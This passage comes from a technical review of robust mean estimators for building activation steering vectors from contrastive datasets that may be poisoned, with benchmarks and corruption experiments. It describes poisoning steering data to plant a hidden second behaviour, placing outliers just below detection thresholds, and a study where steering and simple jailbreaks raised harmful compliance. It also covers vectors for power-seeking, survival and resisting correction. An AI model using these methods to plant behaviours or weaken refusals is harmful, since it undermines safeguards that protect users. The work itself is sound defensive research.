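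They also ran the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, to which they had added artificial noise. It removed most of the noise, but also some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the authors think it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. The filter could likewise remove four good examples in an unusual style from a steering dataset.

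### Outliers in several directions

An attacker can split the outliers into several clusters that pull in different directions. The filter then has to deal with these directions one after another, which can take as many as d rounds, as Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, point out. Their method looks at many directions at once. From the covariance matrix Σ it computes a matrix of weights,

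U = exp(βΣ) / tr exp(βΣ),

where exp is the matrix exponential and dividing by the trace (tr) makes the weights add up to 1. Each example xᵢ then gets the score

qᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ U (xᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ is the current mean. The score is a squared distance in which a direction counts for more if the data vary more along it. The name comes from a measure of entropy in quantum physics, which the matrix U keeps high so that the weight doesn't all go to one direction.

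The number β sets how strongly the score favors high-variance directions. (Dong and colleagues call it α, but it is unrelated to steering strength.) At β = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is just the squared distance from the mean divided by d. When β is very large, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the filter. Dong and colleagues recommend β = 4 after dividing Σ by its largest eigenvalue. If the variance is 10 in one direction, 9 in another and 1 everywhere else, the weights are then in the ratio 55 : 37 : 1.5. The filter would ignore the second direction in its first round, while the score gives it two thirds of the top direction's weight.

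The algorithm removes or down-weights the examples with the highest scores and repeats. Its running time is nearly proportional to n · d, the size of the dataset. For sub-Gaussian examples with a variance of 1 in every direction, the error is of order

ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n).

The second term is sampling noise, the error that the mean of n clean examples would have anyway. The filter's requirement comes from this term, because √(d/n) is smaller than ε only if n is larger than d/ε².

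Equal variance in every direction is a strong assumption, and there is no reason to expect activations to satisfy it. Dong and colleagues whiten the data, rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in all directions, and estimate the scales from a separate clean dataset of a similar kind. For steering, activations from ordinary text are easy to collect, but they may vary differently from those in the steering dataset. Estimating the scales from the corrupted examples themselves is unrealistic. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that their method for this needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, which is about 1.7 billion for d = 4096 and ε = 0.1.

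Lai and colleagues use a different method to guard against decoys, which are a few outliers placed far out on both sides of the mean. Decoys create a large variance in a direction in which the mean hasn't moved, so the top eigenvector points the wrong way. The method first reduces the weight of distant examples, so that the outliers can't add enough variance to inflate half of all the directions at once. It then takes the weighted mean in the half with the least variance and repeats the procedure in the other half. Twelve halvings take it from 4,096 dimensions to one, where it uses the median. The error is of order ε√log d, or about 0.29 in the example, so it still grows with the dimension, but very slowly.

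### Estimators built for rare extremes

Two other estimators often appear in the same comparisons, although they were designed for a different problem, rare and extreme values in clean data. Gupta and colleagues call the median of means the classic solution for one-dimensional data. With 800 examples, one might form ten groups of 80, average each group, and take the median of the ten averages. In many dimensions, the simplest version takes the median separately in each coordinate.

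Four extreme examples can spoil at most four of the ten groups, too few to ruin the median of the group averages. If 80 outliers are spread at random, each group gets about eight, which shifts every group average, and therefore the median, by about 6.4. But if the 80 outliers sit next to each other in an unshuffled file, they can all end up in one group, and the median is then mostly unaffected.

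Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, also assume that nobody has tampered with the data. In many dimensions, the mean of n normally distributed examples has an error close to √(V/n), where V is the total variance over all directions. They sought the same error, including the constant factor, for any distribution with finite variance. Their estimator uses some of the examples to find a rough centre by the median of means. It then averages the data, treating those examples and the t examples furthest from the centre as if they lay exactly at the centre.

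The number t depends on the accuracy and failure probability the user chooses, not on n. Lee and Valiant didn't try to keep the constants small. At the loosest settings their theorem allows, the estimator discards 3.7 million examples, and the theorem requires at least 28 billion examples and 118 million dimensions. Its one-dimensional predecessor, from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020), discards a total weight of about one and a half examples for a failure probability of 1%, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. This is meant to correct for bad luck in sampling, and it doesn't protect against a dataset in which a tenth of the examples are bad. A later paper, *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, addresses the one-dimensional estimator's robustness to outliers, but the √d problem doesn't arise in one dimension.

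In practice, people keep the method's outline but drop its constants. Anderson and Phillips use half of the data to find the rough centre and set t to the expected number of bad examples, which is 80 out of 800. Their simplified variant deletes the t examples farthest from that centre, then averages the remaining examples that weren't in the first half. This is trimming by distance, with a better centre than the corrupted mean. It should remove distant outliers, but Lee and Valiant's theorem doesn't cover it, and it can miss a cluster at distance √d.

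### 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions

For d = 4096 and ε = 0.1, a cluster can bias the mean by 6.4. The best fast algorithms guarantee an error of about 0.15, ignoring constants, but they need about d/ε² = 410,000 examples. The datasets that Anderson and colleagues used had 800. With n = 800, sampling noise alone is √(4096/800), or about 2.3. An estimator that deleted exactly the 80 bad examples would still have an error of 2.4, compared with 6.8 for the corrupted mean with sampling noise included.

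Robust estimation is more useful for steering than that comparison suggests. Sampling noise is spread over all 4,096 directions and is only about 0.04 in any one direction chosen in advance, while the bias of 6.4 lies entirely in the direction the attacker chose. A perfect filter would therefore reduce the total error by a factor of less than three, but it would reduce the error along the planted behaviour from 6.4 to about 0.04. For someone worried about a hidden second effect, the error along the planted behaviour matters more than the total.

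The filter as published can't get there with so few examples, because its stopping rule fails. Anderson and Phillips report that the original code uses the threshold 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is about 1.7 for ε = 0.1. But 800 examples can vary around their own mean in at most 799 directions, and the total variance of about 4,096 has to fit into these. The average over those directions is already 5.1. The top eigenvalue of clean, normally distributed data is close to

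(1 + √(d/n))² = 10.6.

So the test rejects clean data, and the filter starts deleting good examples. Deleting them makes the problem worse because the top eigenvalue grows as n shrinks. With 400 clean examples left, it would be about 17.6. The filter could keep deleting until hardly any examples remain.

Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t is now a safety margin that they set to 10. For 800 examples this gives 13.1. They prove that clean normal data exceed it with a probability of at most 3 · exp(−t²/8), or about one in 90,000. When n is much larger than d, the new terms vanish and the threshold approaches 1. The proof requires d/n to be at most 16, so with 4,096 dimensions it needs at least 256 examples. A dataset of 20 pairs, like the ones Aidakhmetov and colleagues used, is well outside its range.

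A higher threshold also lets more outliers through. A tight cluster that makes up 10% of the data and lies at a distance r from the clean mean brings the variance in its direction to about 0.9 + 0.09r². To stay below the threshold of 13.1, r can be at most about 11.6, which limits the bias to about 1.2. With plenty of data and the old threshold, r could be at most 3.0 and the bias at most 0.3. A bias of 1.2 is still less than a fifth of what the same number of outliers can cause in the plain mean.

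All of these figures assume equal variance in every direction. If the variance is equal but unknown, Anderson and Phillips divide the data by an estimate of the standard deviation before they filter. They prefer to overestimate it, because an underestimate makes even clean data fail the test. This rescaling doesn't help if some directions vary more than others. Suppose a harmless feature of the texts, such as their length, accounts for 9% of the total variance. After rescaling, its direction has a variance of 0.09 · 4096, or about 370, the same as for the planted cluster. The filter would then start by deleting texts of unusual length.

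A developer who has run one of these estimators will also want to know how far off the result might be. If they know an upper limit on ε, they can work this out from the guarantee. If they don't, the question is much harder, as Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, prove for normally distributed data. Fast algorithms can achieve an error of order √(d/n) + ε under Huber's model without knowing ε. But a region that reliably contains the true mean, when all one knows is that ε is at most 5%, must have a width of order

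1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

With 100 examples per dimension and 1% contamination, the error is of order 0.11, while the width of the region is of order 0.93. The first term of the width remains even if the data are clean, and halving it would take 100 million examples per dimension. Checking examples by hand is a far easier way to limit ε. If a reviewer who can recognise a bad pair looks at 100 pairs drawn at random and finds none, the share of bad pairs is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

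## Simulations and embedding tests of robust means

The guarantees for robust means require far more examples than a steering dataset has, but an estimator may still work when the conditions of its proof don't hold. Researchers can test this by adding outliers to data with a known mean and measuring each estimate's error. Earlier tests, including those by Diakonikolas and colleagues, mostly used many more examples than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips ran the first large comparison in which the number of dimensions was close to or greater than the number of examples.

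### Simulated data

By default, Anderson and Phillips used 500 examples in 500 dimensions, and 10% of the examples were outliers. The clean examples came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. They measured error as the distance between the estimate and the true mean, averaged over five runs. Their benchmark was the clean mean, which is the mean of the clean examples alone. It can't be computed in practice without knowing which examples are outliers. Sampling noise gives it an error of about √(500/450) = 1.05, and a robust estimator can't be expected to do much better.

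Anderson and Phillips's main test puts the outliers in a tight cluster √500, or about 22.4, from the true mean, the same distance as a typical clean example. Other tests use two such clusters 75 degrees apart, or outliers that exceed the true mean by a random amount between 0 and 2 in each coordinate. A scheme from Diakonikolas and colleagues combines subtle outliers with some that stand out in two coordinates. Anderson and Phillips also tried obvious outliers, at 10 and 20 times the typical distance, alone and mixed with subtle ones.

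The table shows their results for a simple case. The corrected versions use the higher threshold that allows for a shortage of examples. Two of the methods are new here. One uses gradient descent to shift weight away from examples that add to the largest variance, and the other solves a semidefinite program (a kind of optimisation problem over matrices) to keep as many examples as possible while limiting that variance.

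| Estimator | Error, 500 examples | Error, 200 examples | Seconds, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Entropy scoring, original | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Filter, corrected | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Filter, original | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Lai and colleagues' halving method | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
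| Semidefinite program, corrected | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |
| Semidefinite program, original | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |

The plain mean does about as badly as theory predicts. A cluster at distance √d should shift it by 0.1 · √500 = 2.24, and sampling noise brings the expected error to about 2.43. Corrected entropy scoring has an error of 1.04, which is indistinguishable from the clean mean's. With only 200 examples, the clean mean has an error of about 1.67, and the best estimators match it.

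The original entropy scoring does very badly, with an error of 20.81. A single clean example lies about 22.4 from the true mean, so this is roughly the error one would get by deleting almost the whole dataset and averaging the one or two examples left. Anderson and Phillips confirm that the original algorithms keep deleting until very few examples remain. With enough data, both algorithms abruptly start to work and then match their corrected versions. Running the original code on a small steering dataset could therefore do far more damage than the outliers.

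Four simpler methods had considerably larger errors against the cluster than the corrected methods did, even with plenty of data: the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, a coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator. At high contamination, they did worse than the plain mean. This is expected for the geometric median because the balance of pulls described earlier gives a shift of 2.5 in this design, compared with 2.24 for the plain mean. Simplified Lee–Valiant trims by distance, so it can delete clean examples and keep the cluster.

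Simplified Lee–Valiant is also hard to predict. As expected, it nearly matched the clean mean when the outliers were very far away. But it also did so, except at high contamination, when Anderson and Phillips raised the clean data's standard deviation from 1 to 5 and moved the outlier cluster out in proportion. Apart from making the cluster relatively tighter, this only changes the units, so it's odd that it helped so much.

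At 10% contamination, the median of means came close to the clean mean, especially with larger datasets. That is better than it should have done if the outliers were spread at random over its ten groups. The outliers may have been next to each other in the data and filled a single group, which would also fit the finding that three groups work better than ten once contamination exceeds about 15%. The method may offer much less protection on a shuffled dataset.

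### Other kinds of clean and corrupted data

No method beat the plain mean when an adversary only removed clean examples. Anderson and Phillips deleted the 10% of examples that were most extreme in some direction, which shifts the mean only slightly compared with the sampling noise and leaves no outliers to find. The corrected methods nearly matched the plain mean, while the coordinate-wise median and the median of means did clearly worse. Robust means therefore won't help a developer whose supplier has quietly left out the best demonstrations of a trait.

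No estimator noticeably beat the plain mean on entirely clean data either. Most had about the same error as the plain mean, so using one as a precaution adds little error. The exceptions include simplified Lee–Valiant and the trimmed mean, which always delete a share of the examples equal to the expected share of outliers. Setting that share higher makes them discard more good data.

In most of the simulations, the estimators that need a guess of ε received the true value, which a user won't have. In a separate test, Anderson and Phillips fixed the true contamination at 20% and varied the guess from 1% to 46%. The results for the corrected filter and entropy scoring hardly changed. Gradient descent got worse when the guess was too low, and simplified Lee–Valiant got worse on some data as the guess rose.

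They also tested distributions other than the normal. With Laplace and Poisson data, the best methods did about as well as before. With a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many extreme values, entropy scoring, the filter and two other methods beat the clean mean, because the mean is a poor estimator for such data.

Several methods did worse when the clean examples were a mixture of three separate groups. Entropy scoring had irregular patches of high error, and the filter, gradient descent and the method of Lai and colleagues got much worse as contamination rose. Anderson and Phillips suspect that these methods sometimes delete a whole group of clean examples as outliers. Examples in a steering dataset written from a handful of templates could form similar groups.

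### The word "field" in four language models

For a more realistic test, Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences in which "field" means open land and 400 in which it means a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four language models and took each model's last-layer vector for the word "field", which has 384 dimensions in MiniLM, 512 in T5, and 768 in BERT and ALBERT. They then replaced between 0 and 45% of the land vectors with study vectors, keeping the total at 400, and tried to recover the mean of the land vectors. This resembles coordinated corruption, because the outliers are all well-formed examples of the same other meaning.

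Corrected entropy scoring nearly matched the clean mean in all four models. Simplified Lee–Valiant had done badly against the simulated cluster, but here it was almost as good as entropy scoring, except in MiniLM at higher contamination. The median of means always beat the plain mean by a wide margin. The filter was nearly perfect in simulation but failed very badly in every model, and Lai and colleagues' method gave inconsistent results. When Anderson and Phillips swapped the roles of land and study, the overall pattern stayed the same, but simplified Lee–Valiant was now clearly worse than the clean mean in MiniLM at every level of contamination.

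The filter also failed when there were no outliers. The true mean of the land vectors is unknown, so Anderson and Phillips left out one vector at a time, estimated the mean from the rest and measured its distance to the omitted vector. No method significantly beat the plain mean, and the filter was much worse. Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the filter's requiring knowledge of how much clean data vary in each direction.

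Two features make this test easier than a real application. The 400 land vectors both define the true mean and supply the clean examples, so the clean mean has almost no sampling error. Some sentences are also repeated, although Anderson and Phillips asked for unique ones. "The field was a vibrant green after the rain" appears at least six times in the published list. Repeated sentences give identical vectors, so there are fewer than 400 independent examples.

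### Early halting

Entropy scoring did well on the embeddings only because of an extra rule that Anderson and Phillips call early halting. Once the algorithm has deleted more than twice the expected share of outliers, it stops and returns the mean of the remaining examples. With an expected share of 10%, it deletes about 5% of the examples per round, so it passes this limit around the fifth round. In the simulations with normal data, it almost never passed the limit.

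In tests on MiniLM and BERT embeddings, entropy scoring without early halting had significantly larger errors than the plain mean on clean vectors, and far larger errors than the clean mean on contaminated ones. Its results also varied much more from run to run. The usual test for outliers evidently fails on such data, since the algorithm keeps deleting examples long after the outliers should be gone. The ranking does work, since the highest scores go mostly to real outliers, and a fixed limit stops the algorithm before it deletes too many good examples.

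With early halting, entropy scoring needs a reasonable guess of ε. It performed worse when the guess was too low, but a guess that was too high did no harm, so it is safer for a developer to overestimate ε.

The same rule hardly helped the filter. Anderson and Phillips also gave the filter the same fixed quota per round that entropy scoring uses, so the two differed only in how they score examples. This helped a good deal on clean vectors, but on contaminated ones the filter still did worse than the plain mean, except at high contamination. Its main weakness therefore seems to be that it uses only one direction at a time, and in real embeddings the direction of largest variance is often unrelated to the outliers.

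### Images and word vectors

Anderson and Phillips repeated the test with pictures of cats contaminated by pictures of dogs, using 1,000 pictures and four image models with 512 to 2,048 dimensions. They also tested 100 pleasant words contaminated by unpleasant ones, using vectors from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The table compares the estimators across all the tests.

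| Estimator | Simulated cluster | "Field" vectors | Images | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy scoring, corrected | Close to clean mean | Close to clean mean | Close to clean mean | Best in 200 and 300 dimensions, but well short of clean mean |
| Median of means | Close to clean mean at 10% | Much better than plain mean | Better than plain mean | No clear advantage |
| Simplified Lee–Valiant | Poor | Close to clean mean, except in MiniLM | No better than plain mean at 10% | Slightly better than plain mean |
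| Filter, corrected | Close to clean mean | Far worse than plain mean | Far worse than plain mean | Same as plain mean |

Only entropy scoring ranked near the top in all the tests, and on the real data it did so with early halting. Other methods still beat it on 50- and 100-dimensional word vectors.

On the image vectors, Anderson and Phillips tested up to 5,000 examples in 512 dimensions. Even with more data, only entropy scoring and the median of means consistently beat the plain mean at 10% contamination. A shortage of examples explains why the original algorithms collapse in simulation, but the corrected filter fails on real embeddings because of the shape of the data.

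### From the mean to a steered model

All these tests measure error as the distance between two means, which understates the benefit along the planted direction. In the default simulation, the plain mean is off by 2.24 in that direction, while the error of corrected entropy scoring is close to pure sampling noise, which is about 0.05 in any one direction.

Other differences make the results less reassuring. An estimator that treats the positives and negatives separately may delete one half of a contrastive pair and keep the other, so the pair's topic no longer cancels. The error also has to be small compared with the length of the steering vector, but a test that estimates a single mean has no steering vector. Anderson and Phillips didn't steer a model or run a monitor, so their errors can't be converted into a change in refusals or missed attacks. Their contaminated "field" tests had at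 most 1.9 dimensions per example, compared with 5.1 for 800 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

Their outliers were also not designed to evade the defence. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), a paper on combining results from machines that may send false ones, warns that attackers can place outliers just below a cautious threshold. In the default design, a cluster 6 units from the true mean, instead of 22.4, should escape detection at the corrected threshold and still shift the mean by 0.6.

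*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) tests how much contamination four newer methods can tolerate. The methods gradually reweight the examples, and the tests used 500 examples in 5 or 10 dimensions, so they don't show how the methods perform with few examples. All four came close to the best possible result up to 30% contamination and broke down between 30% and 40%, near the limit of one third in the paper's theory. At 45%, the reweighted data had less variance than clean data, but the mean was far off. The outliers all sat at one point, so a method that looks for low variance ends up favouring them.

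Anderson and colleagues compared estimators on steering data with more dimensions than examples. Lee–Valiant performed best, and entropy scoring often detected no outliers.

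## Anomalies in datasets nobody attacked

A dataset can distort a difference of means even if nobody has tampered with it. Language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, and people collect examples that favour one topic, contradict each other or have the wrong label. Robust estimates of the mean work well against a few enormous activations, but they can worsen the bias from an uneven mix of topics.

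### Tokens with enormous activations

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the mean of a model's activations with their geometric median in 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. In 15 models the two nearly agreed. In the other four, a small share of tokens had such long activations that the mean was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of those four, the two also differed considerably in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.72.

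Two of the four affected models, DINOv3-B and DINOv3-7B, are image models. The other two, ModernBERT and ModernBERT-Large, are encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text. The sample's text generators, GPT-2 and two Pythia models, didn't have the problem, but they are small and old, so their results are weak evidence about the chat models people steer today.

Simon and colleagues were also studying something other than steering: sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Some features are "dead", meaning they never respond to any input, and subtracting the centre of the activations beforehand usually prevents most of this. In the worst-affected layer of ModernBERT, however, subtracting the ordinary mean raised the share of dead features at the start of training from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric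 median lowered it to zero, and trimmed means and the coordinate-wise median worked about equally well. This is an easy case for robust estimators because the outliers are few and far from the rest of the data.

Whether such tokens affect a steering vector depends on where the developer records the activations. Panickssery and colleagues recorded them only at the answer letter, so an extreme token earlier in the text isn't directly included in their average. Other methods average over all tokens of a text. If both texts in a pair contain the same extreme token, its effect cancels only if they are equally long. Suppose one token in every text has an activation of length 1,000, always in the same direction. It contributes 25 to the average of a 40-token text and 20 to that of a 50-token text. If the positives are consistently the longer ones, the steering vector gains a component of length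 5 that reflects only text length. This component is longer than the clean vector in the earlier examples. A robust mean of the texts' averages wouldn't remove it, since every text contains such a token. The developer would have to drop the token before averaging each text.

### A topic that most of the examples share

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how a lopsided mix of topics affects a steering vector. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include fishing and dog training. They sorted the example texts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

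One of the methods they tested, grand-mean centring, takes the mean of a concept's examples and subtracts the average of all the concepts' means. On the skewed data, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. Its benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 on the balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data. When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to subtract the topic component from the skewed vector, the score rose to 0.583. The skewed examples therefore still contained the concept, and the topic component had lowered the score.

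A robust mean would not have repaired this vector, because it estimates the centre of the majority, and the majority shares the topic. Suppose texts on the main topic lie a distance T further along the topic direction than other texts, and make up 90% of the positive examples but only 20% of the comparison data. The difference of means then has an unwanted component of 0.7T. An estimator that deletes the other 10% of positives as outliers raises this component to 0.8T. If the on-topic positives count as corrupted, the contamination fraction is 90%, far above the limit of one half for any estimator. Yet each of them may be a good example of the concept, so a reviewer who checks them one by one would find nothing wrong.

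To recognise the topic as unwanted, a method needs information from outside the concept's own examples. Xenos and colleagues get it from the examples of other concepts. For each concept c they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far its examples lie from the common centre in every direction. For the target concept t they then form

A = S_t − λ · (average of S_c over the other concepts),

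where λ sets how much the other concepts count. They take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues and keep only the part of the steering vector that lies in the space these span. Texts about any concept vary in topic, so topic directions get low eigenvalues and drop out. On the skewed data this method scored 0.543, which is 88% of its score on the balanced data, and its vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071.

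If a topic occurs only among the target's examples, the other concepts don't vary along it, so the projection has no basis for removing it. The projection also needs data on other concepts, although five to ten concepts gave most of the benefit on AxBench. Xenos and colleagues warn that the scatter matrices become unreliable with few examples per concept, which would be a problem for datasets of 20 pairs.

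Since Xenos and colleagues created the skew themselves, the test doesn't show how common such skews are. On ordinary AxBench data, the same projection improved the score of a plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three language models. This suggests unwanted directions are common even without a planted skew, though the projection may also remove ordinary sampling noise. In one example, the words that best matched a Qwen model's difference-of-means vector for date-related programming were words for negotiations, conditions and interests. After the projection, the best matches were pieces of code that handle dates.

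Contrastive pairs offer some protection against an unbalanced set of questions, because a topic that both texts in a pair share mostly cancels out. Features that differ within the pairs remain, so if the positive answers are usually longer or contain more bullet points, the vector will include length or formatting.

### Pairs that point in different directions

Even when all the pairs in a dataset are written for the same trait, their activation differences can point in different directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used the smaller Llama 2 chat model to study 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. He computed a steering vector from 250 pairs in each dataset, then measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and that vector. The differences were closely aligned with the vector in the six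 datasets that steered best, but widely scattered in the six that steered worst, where some were at right angles to it.

The average of these similarities is nearly the same as r, the length of the average after scaling every pair to length 1. As shown earlier, opposed pairs can cancel such an average once they make up a share r/(1 + r) of the dataset. This share shrinks as r falls, so the datasets that already steer badly when clean should also be the easiest to corrupt.

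More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector computed from 150 randomly chosen pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs. The average can therefore be stable even when many individual pairs don't share its direction.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 500 new questions per dataset. In about a third of cases, adding the vector made the answer that shows the trait less likely. The share ranged from 3% in one dataset to 50% in another. These figures count test questions, not bad training pairs, and even a vector built from flawless pairs can fail on some questions. Im and Li point out that their theorem concerns only the average error, so the difference of means may not work well for every example, particularly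 outliers.

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues had already found that steering on these datasets often had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun recounts that they traced part of the problem to the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as A over B, which persisted even with balanced training data. They also found that mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in a Llama and a Qwen model, so the difficulty seems to come more from the dataset than from the model.

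Braun and colleagues also varied the format of the training prompts, for example by adding an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles, yet on average the formats steered about equally well. If a suspect vector and a clean one come from different prompt formats, a large angle between them may therefore be due to the format rather than corruption.

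### Clean vectors that change refusals

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors from ordinary datasets can make a model much easier or harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). They took vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none explicitly about refusal, and added them to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They sent the models 100 harmful requests, in some runs with a simple jailbreak that either forbade typical refusal phrases or told the model to start its reply with a given sentence.

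Depending on the vector, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 4% of the plain requests without steering, 42% with the self-awareness vector, and 80% with both the vector and a jailbreak. The 38-point rise without a jailbreak is an extreme case, since most vectors changed that rate by less than 15 points.

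Li and colleagues attribute these changes to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, which they computed as the mean activation on harmful instructions minus that on harmless ones. Jailbreaks tended to succeed more often with vectors that pointed against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. For the jailbreak that dictates the first sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, while the smallest model showed no clear relationship. Even a modest overlap can have a large effect. In the largest model, lowering the cosine similarity with the refusal direction by 0.1 was associated with an increase in jailbreak success of about 19 percentage points per unit of steering strength, compared with about four points in the Llama model.

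This side effect is hard to predict from the behaviour's name. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the sycophancy vector generally made the models more compliant with harmful requests, but the vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less compliant. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them.

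Li and colleagues subtracted the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. This shrank the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, even though the overlap with that direction predicts the side effect well. They suggest that several directions may govern refusal, and that later layers may recreate the component they removed. The correlation also doesn't show that the overlap alone causes the side effect, because vectors that overlap with this direction may also overlap with other safety-related directions.

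Attackers can create such an overlap on purpose, but these results show that it also arises without them, so someone who finds that a downloaded vector weakens refusals can't conclude that its dataset was poisoned. A fairer test would compare it with a vector for the same behaviour built from examples they trust.

### Wrong labels and unusual examples

Measured rates of label error in model-written contrastive datasets are hard to find. Papers more often describe how their authors filtered the data. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes training data for a safety classifier, reports that many public safety datasets contain wrong labels. Its developers removed every example whose label did not match the one a language model gave. *Persona Matters* and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) both describe filters like the one in *Persona Vectors in Games*, in which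 a second model judges whether an answer shows the trait. The researchers also discarded answers that the judge scored below 50 out of 100 for coherence.

The share of examples that a filter discards can differ from the dataset's error rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that the judge is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the label is correct. It will disagree with 90 of the wrong labels and with 90 of the 900 correct ones. The filter discards these 180 examples, and the remaining 820 include ten errors. Filtering therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1.2%, but a developer who took the 18% disagreement for the original error rate would overestimate it by nearly a factor of two. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the examples, more errors will survive.

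In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a filter rejected good data. The researchers had GPT-4o write 500 pairs of word lists for each contrast between two concepts, and automatic filters kept about 165 of them. One check was meant to reject words so close in meaning to the target word that they would give it away. For the behaviour "honesty", it rejected "truthful", a legitimate clue, so the researchers switched that check off.

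Activations alone can't settle such cases either. In a dataset on willingness to manipulate people from Braun's thesis, one question is whether the model would say that it always communicates its true motives, even at the cost of its goals. The trait answer is "No". If the trait answer to most other questions is "Yes", this pair's activation difference contains "No" minus "Yes", while most of the others contain the reverse. The difference may therefore point away from the average, as it would if the labels were swapped, even though the pair is labeled correctly. A filter that deleted all such pairs would leave a vector that partly represents saying yes.

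A person reading the question can see that the label is right. But without a reliable label for every example, nobody can tell how much of a vector's error comes from bad examples and how much from unusual but valid ones. To measure the effect of bad examples, researchers have to start with a dataset they trust and corrupt it themselves.

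## Controlled corruption of steering datasets

Anderson and colleagues corrupted the data for six behaviours by known amounts and measured how well the resulting vectors still steered. The behaviours are coordinating with other AI systems, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, resisting correction and preferring immediate rewards. For each behaviour, they corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs and tested the vectors on the 200 held-out questions. They ran everything three times, on small chat models from 2024: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 billion each.

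Every test question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Before a model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The main measure, the average score, is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over the questions. This definition comes from *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group.

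Anderson and colleagues chose the steering strength α using the clean vectors. For each model and behaviour, they tried strengths from −2 to 2 and picked the largest one up to which the score kept rising. They used the same α for the corrupted vectors, which affects how much harm the corruption appears to do.

### A cone of usable directions

Anderson and colleagues rotated the steering vectors by adding outliers directly to the activations. Steering kept working up to moderate angles in all three models and for all six behaviours, although the results often varied a lot between runs. They conclude that all directions within a cone around the clean vector steer effectively.

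Simple geometry explains part of this. A vector that turns by 30 degrees without changing its length keeps 87% of its component along the clean direction, and at 45 degrees it keeps 71%. But at 30 degrees it also has a perpendicular component half as long as the whole vector. Most perpendicular directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably don't affect behaviour much, but one that an attacker picked because it represents some other behaviour would. The test only scored the intended behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether a turned vector is safe to use.

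Some of the rotated vectors steered better than the clean one, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the high number of dimensions. This is less surprising if the difference of means was never the best steering direction. Im and Li's proof in its favour is about distances between activations and doesn't directly cover how the model then behaves.

### Random text and swapped labels

Replacing pairs with random text had little effect on steering for most models and behaviours. As predicted, the vector kept its direction. The expected loss of length is modest, since the vector keeps 1 − ε of its length, or 60% at ε = 0.4. Swapping labels harmed steering more, again without changing the vector's direction much. This also fits the prediction, since the vector should keep only 1 − 2ε of its length, or 20% at ε = 0.4.

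The choice of α helps explain why the damage starts slowly. Near the largest α at which the score still rises, the curve is often nearly flat, so a slightly shorter vector steers almost as well. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical score curve, a parabola that peaks at the chosen α, and compares it with a user who steers more gently, where the score rises in a straight line. The figures are shares of the clean steering effect.

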